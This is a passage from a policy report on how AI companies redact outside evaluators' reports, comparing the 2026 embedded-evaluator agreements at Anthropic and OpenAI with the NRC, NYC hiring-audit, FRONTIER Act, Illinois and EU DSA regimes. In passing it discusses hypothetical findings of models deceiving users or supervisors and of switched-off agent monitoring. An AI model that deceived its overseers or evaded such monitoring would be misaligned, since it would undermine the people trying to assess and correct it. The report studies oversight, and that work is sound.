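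The November notice also shows how little the standard wording guarantees. METR wrote that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. Under the test it used in May and August, that would have been enough for a clean statement, even though readers could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded it. METR instead disclosed this limitation at the top. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day, METR used a notice closer to the standard form, stating that the report describes all the important redactions.

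Readers can still learn something from a clean statement. In it, METR publicly states that it is not hiding the existence of any important missing evidence, and a false claim would badly damage METR because its work depends on its reputation. The November notice makes the earlier clean statements somewhat more believable because it shows that METR will publish an unfavorable one.

But the statement covers only information that was important to METR's own conclusions, so METR can give a clean statement even when a report leaves out everything another reader wanted to know. A business that keeps its data on Hugging Face might care most about how far the breach went, which the August report does not cover. A competitor's safety team might want the redacted training details to avoid the same mistake.

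It also depends on METR's judgment of what is important, which outsiders cannot check without the missing text. A month later, Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, argued in a personal capacity that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. METR's November assessment partly addresses this objection with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A similar table in the earlier reports, with a rough count of the cuts METR considered unimportant, would have let readers judge for themselves how much was missing.

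## The 2026 talks over what evaluators inside AI companies may publish

METR negotiated the terms of its 2026 reports one engagement at a time. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI made a broader promise that outside evaluators would work inside the companies and be free to publish what they found. The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what that freedom covered. The agreements made public by December let evaluators publish their own conclusions, but the companies can still remove confidential evidence.

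### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first promise on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

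Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. But bank supervisors work for the state, so a bank cannot send them away, and in the United States most of what they find stays confidential. Amodei's evaluators would have less power, so their influence would depend much more on what they could publish.

Amodei also explained why Anthropic's own reports were not enough. The company already published hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Reuters reported that Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to release their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

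Neither phrase rules out redaction. A company could remove half the evidence from a report, leave every conclusion unchanged, and still say it had exercised no editorial control over the key findings. Anthropic came close to doing this in November when it redacted parts of METR's acceleration assessment.

Anthropic clarified the exception in its October update on evaluators. Where it withholds information from the public, it wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. Under this approach, the evaluator's judgment partly replaces facts the public can't see.

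OpenAI also wanted control over timing. Constantin (2026) reported on September 22, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company had published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such time so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before the company has repaired it. The case for delay is good if an evaluator finds a simple way to switch off a model's safeguards. It is weaker if the evaluator finds that the company's tests are poor, because an attacker gains little from knowing that, while customers may already be relying on the tests.

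At that point, OpenAI had promised to let outsiders assess its models during training but had not named any partners or set terms of access, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

### What the companies wanted in the contracts

On October 13, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

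Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before determined their own methods and findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and sign off reports while they learned how its models work. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes Anthropic's position in much the same way.

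The right to sign off a report is hard to reconcile with a promise of publication "without editorial control". Anthropic's reason for it also concerns competence rather than secrecy. A newcomer might well misread a test result, but Anthropic could deal with that by commenting on the draft or publishing a reply, without having the power to stop the report. How much the right restricts publication depends largely on how long a firm counts as new.

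The exception probably covers Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic appointed in September as its first named embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, although according to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its announcement that this was not how it should work. If Anthropic can also approve Faculty's reports, Faculty has much less independence than METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations.

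Anthropic's account of its more established partners was not entirely accurate either, at least for work already under way. A week after the Reuters story, METR published the October review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced its new approach. The more generous terms therefore seem to apply to newer agreements.

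OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. According to Stan, it told Reuters that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. This gives OpenAI a right to clear material before publication, and gives evaluators at least permission, and possibly a duty, to warn readers.

The word "large" is the weak point, since one missing percentage can matter more than forty missing pages about computer systems. METR's redaction summary statement has a better test, which is how important the missing material is to the conclusions.

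### Trade secrets in the evaluators' heads

Both companies defended their demands by citing trade secrets. They worried about the reports and about the evaluators, who might take proprietary information to rivals.

The concern is more serious for embedded evaluators than it was for earlier ones. METR has six people at Anthropic with company hardware, workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). People in that position will learn many things they would never think of putting in a report. Redaction would not stop someone who later joins a competitor from using a training method they remember.

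This is a stronger argument for rules on evaluators' conduct, such as nondisclosure agreements, than for control over publication. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed two such rules, which would have company employees observe embedded teams as they worked and prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

An observer could notice an evaluator copying files unrelated to the assessment. But the observer would also see which records the evaluator opened and which questions worried them, so the company could prepare its response before any draft existed. An observer would do the most harm in interviews, because an engineer who thinks the company's monitoring is inadequate is unlikely to say so with a colleague taking notes. Anthropic let METR contact employees privately during the 2025 pilot, so the company has managed without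 an observer before.

A ban on working at two companies would have different drawbacks. METR could write its *Frontier Risk Report* because it had access to four companies, and an evaluator that has seen several companies' safeguards can better judge whether one company's are unusually weak. Few people can do this work, and if each could work with only one company at a time, each company would in effect have its own evaluators, who might then depend on it too much to quarrel with it.

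The strictest version of the ban seems to have been dropped. METR started its embedded work at Anthropic in October, and by mid-November OpenAI had also named it as an assessor. The companies could still require METR to assign different staff to each. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, which suggests OpenAI preferred to restrict when people can move between jobs.

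### A contract with two readings

Reuters also saw one contract that was already in use, but accounts of what it allows contradict each other. Stan writes that laboratories using the contract allow review firms to publish confidential details without the company's consent. Other summaries of the Reuters report say the contract forbids this.

Under Stan's reading, an evaluator could publish the growth in computing power behind a new model even if the company objected, which is more freedom than METR has had in any of its 2026 reports. Under the opposite reading, the contract gives the company an ordinary right to clear what the evaluator publishes.

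The stricter reading fits better with everything else known about the talks. OpenAI told Reuters that it usually removes secret details, and the agreements that evaluators announced in November all let the company ask for redactions. Companies so worried about leaks are unlikely to have signed away control of their confidential information. This is an inference, though, and a contract could contain an unusual clause, such as one that lets an evaluator publish confidential details of an urgent danger.

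### What the evaluators asked for

On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out its own conditions for embedded evaluation. The forum is a coalition that includes METR and the institute founded by Miles Brundage. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

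- freedom to publish the results
- protection from retaliation by the company
- access to the board and other governing bodies
- the same systems, data, tools and spaces that an internal assessor would have
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialties and points of view

Freedom to publish depends on the other conditions. An evaluator with full publication rights but poor access can publish only a thin report. Without protection from retaliation, an evaluator may leave out a damaging finding because the company could end the engagement, as METR's concern about its relationships with companies suggests. An evaluator with access to the board can tell the directors if management redacts a finding they ought to know about. If a company has several evaluators, it can't silence criticism by falling out with one.

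The letter did not settle how far freedom to publish extends to a company's secrets. Even an evaluator who strongly favors openness would presumably agree to withhold a working method for making a virus. The harder cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and important evidence.

Two other documents from the same circle of people help with those cases, mainly by making restrictions visible. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behavior of AI models, plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common standard makes it easier to compare contracts and notice what one lacks. The EU had a similar aim when it required auditors under the DSA to annex their contracts, but X blacked out the whole annex. An evaluator that describes its conditions in its own report is less exposed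 to such redaction, if its contract allows this.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes sending unredacted reports to the board, to executives and sometimes to regulators. A redaction would then hide a finding from the public but not from everyone who could act on it. This helps only if the people who read the full report are willing to act. Including regulators is important because a board may have the same commercial reasons for silence as the managers it supervises.

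No US law yet requires any of this, though OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make embedded evaluators mandatory (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Until such a law passes, evaluators have to negotiate each condition.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from conversations with staff, so their freedom to publish is less useful if staff are afraid to talk. A dispute at OpenAI in October raised that concern.

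On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

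Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. An employee could have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that a reasonable policy forbids. Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful, because saying little is the safest choice when they are unsure which conversations are allowed. The open letter asked for protection for evaluators, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, but neither clearly covers an engineer who shares too much when answering an evaluator's question.

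OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research added a restriction on publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo said it cannot publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a system for monitoring AI agents was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the system's logs. If it finds the gap, it can report the finding, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions. If Apollo can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer was right. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

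The rule is sensible in that employees misremember things, and a formal attestation puts the company's name behind a claim that would otherwise rest on one anonymous person. But it gives OpenAI a say over the information that management is least likely to volunteer. A request for attestation might also reveal who had talked, especially if only three people knew about the monitoring gap. After the October dismissals, that risk could keep an employee quiet.

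### What the evaluators had agreed by December

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, and the table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Agreement | Length | What the company may keep out | What the evaluator may tell readers |
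|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended heavily on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable; unconfirmed information from employees | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions; which requests for access OpenAI refused |

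The companies kept control of the evidence, but none of these terms gives them a general right to approve the report. 春夏冬 likewise reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis. The evaluators therefore did better than the companies' position in early October suggested.

Apollo's protection against redactions of unfavorable findings is useful, but the word "simply" limits it. If a test shows that a model often deceives its users, OpenAI cannot remove the result just because it looks bad, but it might still be able to remove it for revealing how the model was trained. Apollo would then have to argue that this reason was a pretext.

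Apollo and Transluce are allowed to describe the limits they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. Transluce may also list refused requests for access, which goes further than METR's redaction notices because those do not cover evidence that a company never shared.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term that either evaluator has disclosed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they found that this model deceived its supervisors far more often than the released ones, they could not publish the result, even if it revealed little about OpenAI's technology. Internal-only models may still matter to outsiders, since an unreleased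 model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI may not need this ban. Apollo plans to publish a report on models' behavior during internal use, with redactions where necessary. If case-by-case redaction protects OpenAI's secrets in that report, it could presumably protect them in Transluce's publications too.

Transluce will send the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. Transluce says the committee is independent of management, which comes close to what the open letter and Brundage and colleagues wanted from boards. But under the terms Transluce has described, no regulator receives the full report, and nobody outside OpenAI's own structure settles disputes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy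 and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks.

The other two OpenAI projects are with METR and Goodfire. METR plans to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it has agreed to. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought its project looked much like contract work.

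Critics objected more to the limits on access than to the redactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and safety researchers told NPR the program fell far short of what the company had promised (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the pilots broke Altman's pledge, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

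At Anthropic, METR has the deeper access and a first published result, the November assessment. Transluce was due to begin its six weeks at OpenAI in early December, so its report is unlikely before mid-January 2027. The two intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early in the year but have not yet agreed the details.

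## Regulator rulings and contents fixed by rule: nuclear filings, hiring audits and bills in Congress

In the 2026 negotiations with evaluators, AI companies kept the final decision about their own secrets. Two other kinds of regulation take that decision away from the company without giving it to the auditor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides each request for secrecy itself, while New York City specifies in advance which figures employers must publish about their hiring software. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let AI developers redact first but have a federal official decide some disputed redactions.

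### How a nuclear company asks for secrecy

The NRC publishes its final records unless one of nine exceptions applies. The exception that matters most to companies covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The rule is 10 CFR 2.390, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Imagine that a company wants a license for a small reactor, and that its application includes test results for a new fuel that it doesn't want competitors to see. The request goes through four steps:

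1. The company marks the first page and every page with confidential material, and gives the ground for secrecy next to each passage. If it forgets, the NRC has no duty to look for secrets and may publish the document.
2. A senior official whose job includes reviewing such information signs a sworn statement. It says where the passages are, why they should stay secret and what specific harm publication would do. If the results belong to a fuel supplier, the supplier must sign.
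3. The NRC decides whether the information is confidential. It considers whether the owner has kept it secret, whether owners customarily do so and have a rational basis for it, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is available in public sources.
4. If the information is confidential, the NRC decides whether the public's right to know "the bases for and effects of" the proposed action outweighs the company's concern for its competitive position.

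The fourth step makes the rule stricter than SB 53, which protects a trade secret without weighing the public interest. The fuel tests would be part of the basis for the license, so the public would have a strong claim to see them. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment did not have to pass a public-interest test.

Even when a request succeeds, the NRC can let some people outside the agency inspect the results. It can give contractors and other officials access under a protective agreement, and parties to a licensing hearing access under a protective order. An engineer for a local group that opposed the reactor might therefore be able to read the fuel data but not publish it. A companion rule for environmental filings, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*, also provides for a non-proprietary summary of the general content of the withheld material.

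If the NRC refuses a company's request to withhold a document, it gives its reasons and the date on which it will publish the document. A company that wants a document back must ask to withdraw it, and the NRC will refuse if, for example, the document is part of the basis for an official decision or someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (2003) that refusing to return a document did not mean the agency intended to release it.

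If the NRC refuses to withhold a document, the company could also ask a federal court to block publication. Otherwise its best chance to avoid disclosure is to withdraw the document before the NRC relies on it, but the application might then lack evidence it needs. A company that wants a license therefore has a strong reason to accept some disclosure. An AI developer that voluntarily invites an evaluator has much less to lose by refusing the next evaluator.

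### What a ruling demands of the regulator

To decide whether the fuel test results can be withheld, the NRC needs staff who know what is already public about similar fuels, can tell whether the claimed harm is plausible, and can judge how well people could understand the licensing decision without the results. The engineers reviewing the reactor would already know much of this. An AI regulator would need comparable staff to decide, for instance, whether publishing a rough range for the growth in computing power behind a model would help a competitor.

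The procedure makes it easier for the NRC to grant a company's request than to refuse it. The NRC must give written reasons for a refusal, but to grant a request it only has to notify the company. The rule gives the public no chance to argue against a request before the decision, so the official may hear only the company's side. The rule also sets no deadline for the decision.

If a regulator approved nearly every request, companies would have little reason to keep their claims narrow. The public might also trust the redactions too much, believing an official had examined each one. The sworn statement would still be useful, because a named manager would have to claim a specific harm and could get into legal trouble for lying.

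Companies might request secrecy only when they have a good case, so a high approval rate would not by itself show that the regulator was careless. The best way to find out would be to have someone else review a sample of the same documents. New York State's Comptroller did something similar with the city agency that checks published hiring audits, and found that the agency had missed most of the problems.

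### The figures New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the tool every year for unequal results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must then post a summary on its website. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the main calculation is:

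impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 35 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

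The city's rules also require the summary to include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. An employer can't redact the 0.70 ratio as commercially sensitive. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must explain why and still give that group's numbers.

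A fixed list can leave out what a reader most needs to know. The hiring audit does not have to cover age, disability or how well the tool identifies people who can do the job. *Null Compliance* calls it a "disparate impact audit" because the tests measure only one kind of bias. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) note that even some auditors who carried out these audits have argued that they are not complete evaluations of hiring tools.

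A list of required contents would be harder to write for audits of the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because that risk has no measure equivalent to the impact ratio. But a regulator could still forbid redacting some facts about an evaluation, such as how many days the evaluator had, which models it tested and what access the company refused. Those facts would help readers judge the conclusion and would rarely be useful to a competitor.

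### Choosing not to publish

Few employers have published these audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected every one they knew of by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In another search, described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 of the legally required notices to candidates.

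Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight could therefore decide that the law does not apply. It doesn't have to publish that decision, so a job applicant can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

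The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Consumer Reports says that most of them met the EEOC's rule of thumb, while other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. The researchers concluded that employers were probably posting good results and withholding bad ones. They suggested that lawyers might advise a company to break Local Law 144 rather than publish evidence that rejected applicants could use in a discrimination lawsuit.

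That choice can save an employer money. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a single violation lasting a year. A large employer might expect a discrimination case to cost far more. The expected penalty is even lower if the employer thinks the city is unlikely to notice the missing audit.

By fixing the contents, the city removed employers' discretion over individual figures, but in practice they still have considerable discretion over whether to publish at all. Readers of X's DSA audit can at least see that text is missing, whereas an employer that publishes nothing leaves no visible redactions.

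DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits, to find and fix gaps before they become liabilities. This could lead to better audits, but legal privilege generally lets employers withhold such a review from regulators and opponents in court, so the public may never see the most candid account of a tool's problems.

### An easy check that the city failed

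DLA Piper also summarizes the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

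Checking a summary against a list of required figures should be much easier than deciding whether a passage is a trade secret. The department still struggled, partly because it did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It relied heavily on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. A regulator that ruled on redactions in AI audit reports would need more expertise and a better way to identify which redactions to examine.

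The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and, where appropriate, having companies demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

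Tougher enforcement should make more unfavorable audits public. It could also lead employers to change how they use the tools, or how they describe that use, so that the law no longer applies.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside examination. For each, the examiner would write a report, and the developer would publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

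The first would be a yearly audit of whether large frontier developers had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. Large frontier developers are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The second is an assessment of whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. It would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. A federally licensed "independent verification organization" would carry it out and report at least every six months. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license these organizations.

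The rules on redaction are looser for compliance audits. The developer could redact to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It would have to describe each redaction, justify it publicly and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But unlike SB 53, the bill does not require redactions to be necessary. "Risk-prevention mechanisms" is also a broad ground, since much of an audit of safety measures would presumably describe them.

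The public version of each six-monthly assessment could omit material "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect one of six interests, such as personal privacy. The verifier would send the full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not change it before the regulator saw it. The head of the assessment would certify that the full report omitted no material information, but no one would have to certify that the redacted version still gave a fair picture.

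The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of any redaction in these assessments that they thought was too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction met the test, and could read the full report in private to do so. The DSA sets no such deadline for the European Commission.

If these rules had governed METR's November assessment, Anthropic would have had to show that each redaction was reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret, public safety or another listed interest. An official who doubted this could have asked for a ruling. But if a developer published on the last permitted day, the ruling could come 60 days after the developer received the report, even if the official asked for a review immediately.

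The bill does not explicitly require the developer to restore the text if it loses. But publishing a report with improper redactions appears to violate the duty to publish, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A developer that left one unjustified redaction in place for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, whereas the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

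Members of the public, including journalists and researchers, could not ask for a review. The verifier could not ask for one either, although it could refer a violation to the attorney general. Excluding the verifier is a weakness, because it would know better than anyone which redactions mattered to its conclusions. The bill also gives the verifier no right to publish its own report, and the developer could impose confidentiality requirements on the verifier.

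The public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get the assessment reports from the Under Secretary either. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She was contrasting the bill with the White House's unpublished framework for testing models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The bill would make oversight more visible than that framework does, but people outside government would still have to rely on the developer's redacted text to question it.

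LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They introduced the bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. As of September 9, LegiScan showed no further action. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Illinois has already required audits

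Illinois went further than California and New York by passing a law, SB 315, that requires audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 despite strong opposition from the technology lobby, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit report must cover the auditor's methods, the kinds of information it reviewed and any material deviations from the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions".

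Illinois allows redaction on the same grounds as California and imposes the same duty to explain it. But the Illinois rules also cover an outside auditor's findings, while California's cover only documents that the developer writes. An Illinois developer could therefore redact the auditor's description of a serious deviation if that was necessary to protect a trade secret. The auditor has no formal say in the redactions, and the developer can forbid the auditor to copy or remove confidential material.

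The state would normally see no more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the law entitles them only to that version even if they ask for access. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but, as in California, officials would have difficulty knowing when to go to court for it.

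| Regime | Who decides first | Test for withholding | Does the regulator get the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC filings | The NRC, at the company's request | The information is confidential, and the public's right to know does not outweigh competitive concerns | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | The developer | The redaction protects a listed interest or complies with the law | Yes |
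| FRONTIER Act, verifier's assessments | The developer, with review by the Under Secretary if an official asks | "Reasonably necessary" to protect a listed interest | Yes |
| Illinois, compliance audits | The developer | "Necessary" to protect a listed interest or comply with the law | No |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could prevent the Illinois audits from ever beginning. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing their own rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. If Congress passed the bill in its July form, redactions in compliance audits would no longer have to be necessary, but a federal regulator could see what the developer had removed.

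## When a government holds the findings: X's risk report in Brussels and model tests in Washington

The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator the full text of an audit so that someone other than the company could judge the redactions. But a government can have its own reasons for secrecy. In Brussels, the European Commission refused to release X's risk report while it was investigating the company. In Washington, officials reportedly told the government's AI testers to stop publishing their results.

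### A request for X's first risk assessment

X sent the Commission its first yearly risk assessment under the DSA on September 14, 2023. Twelve days later, Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the news outlet Follow the Money, asked for a copy. The request, *X's DSA risk assessment* (2023), relied on the EU's law on access to documents, which covers documents that EU institutions receive as well as those they write.

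The document was X's own account of the risks its service might create, not an audit report. An outside auditor wrote X's first audit, which was finished in August 2024. The case still matters for audits because the DSA's rules on publication and redaction are the same for both documents, and most of the Commission's arguments would also apply to an audit report.

The Commission refused in November 2023, citing X's commercial interests, and Fanta asked for a review the next day. Fanta argued that X had already published much about the same subjects, and that what a company tells its regulator about its duties to the public is not a business secret. Fanta compared the risk assessment to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, which customers need to see to judge whether the place is safe.

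The first deadline for an answer was November 30, 2023, but the Commission did not answer until June 20, 2024. In the meantime, it had opened a formal investigation into X, based partly on the risk assessment. It therefore cited the need to protect that investigation as a second reason for refusing, which it could not have done at the first deadline.

### Secrecy for the whole file

An EU institution normally has to read a requested document and decide which passages to withhold. The EU courts allow an exception, called a general presumption of non-disclosure, for certain kinds of files, including those from merger reviews, state aid cases and anti-fraud investigations. The institution may assume that releasing any document in such a file would do harm, and refuse without examining it.

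The Commission argued that DSA investigations are similar to competition cases because only the parties concerned have a right to see the file, officials are bound by professional secrecy, and the Commission has much the same powers. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, issued in November 2025, rejected the comparison. Under the DSA, a platform must publish its risk assessment whether or not the Commission is investigating the platform. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission could not reasonably treat the whole report as confidential.

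The Commission also said that disclosure would lead outsiders to interfere with its investigation. Investigators often need secrecy to protect witnesses or to stop a suspect from learning what evidence they have, but X had written this report itself. Publication might have put public pressure on the Commission, but the Commission was itself announcing which issues it was investigating, and it published preliminary findings against X in July 2024.

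The Commission also argued that disclosure would make platforms and informants reluctant to cooperate. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) answers that large platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't. This is only a partial answer, because the threat of a fine can make a platform file a report but can't easily make it volunteer a problem nobody else has noticed. Still, the Commission could have asked X for its views, withheld the sensitive passages and released the rest.

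In March 2025 the Commission added that public reactions to a risk assessment could disturb the auditors still examining it. The European Ombudsman pointed out that the DSA sets only a deadline for publication, and that several platforms had published a later round of assessments before their audits were complete. Public criticism might help auditors by pointing them to risks the platform had missed. The Commission did not repeat its argument in its final reply.

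### X publishes, and the Commission declines to look again

X published a redacted version on November 27, 2024, the last day allowed and more than fourteen months after the Commission received the report. Fanta complained that X had removed "key parts". The dispute was now about whether the Commission would assess X's redactions itself. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had removed, and explain its reasons for withholding any part.

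The European Commission (2026) refused in its final response on February 19. For the 2023 report, it referred to X's public version and added that it "has not contested the confidential information withheld by X". That could mean officials compared the two versions and found every redaction justified, or only that they never objected. A year earlier, the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it carries out a "substantive assessment" of platforms' redactions. The Ombudsman presumed it had done so for X, but she could not review the result because the Commission had not shared it.

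The European Commission also objected that, if X did not reply to a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves which passages could endanger the service's security or harm its users. But officials have to make the same kind of decision when they check redactions under Article 42(5) of the DSA. The Commission's other worry, that platforms might take it to court, is easier to understand. Because a platform can sue over a passage the Commission releases, while readers have little chance of challenging one it lets the platform keep secret, officials who want to avoid lawsuits will tend to accept redactions.

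Under the access law, an overriding public interest can outweigh both commercial interests and the protection of an investigation. The Commission said that people who want to check a platform's compliance, or to understand the risks of using it, have a private interest, and that many private interests do not add up to a public one. In March 2025 it had written that platforms' handling of systemic risks had a "particularly prominent public interest dimension", but it later explained that this remark was about the platforms' own duty to publish. In its view, the public interest in compliance is best protected when the Commission itself checks for it.

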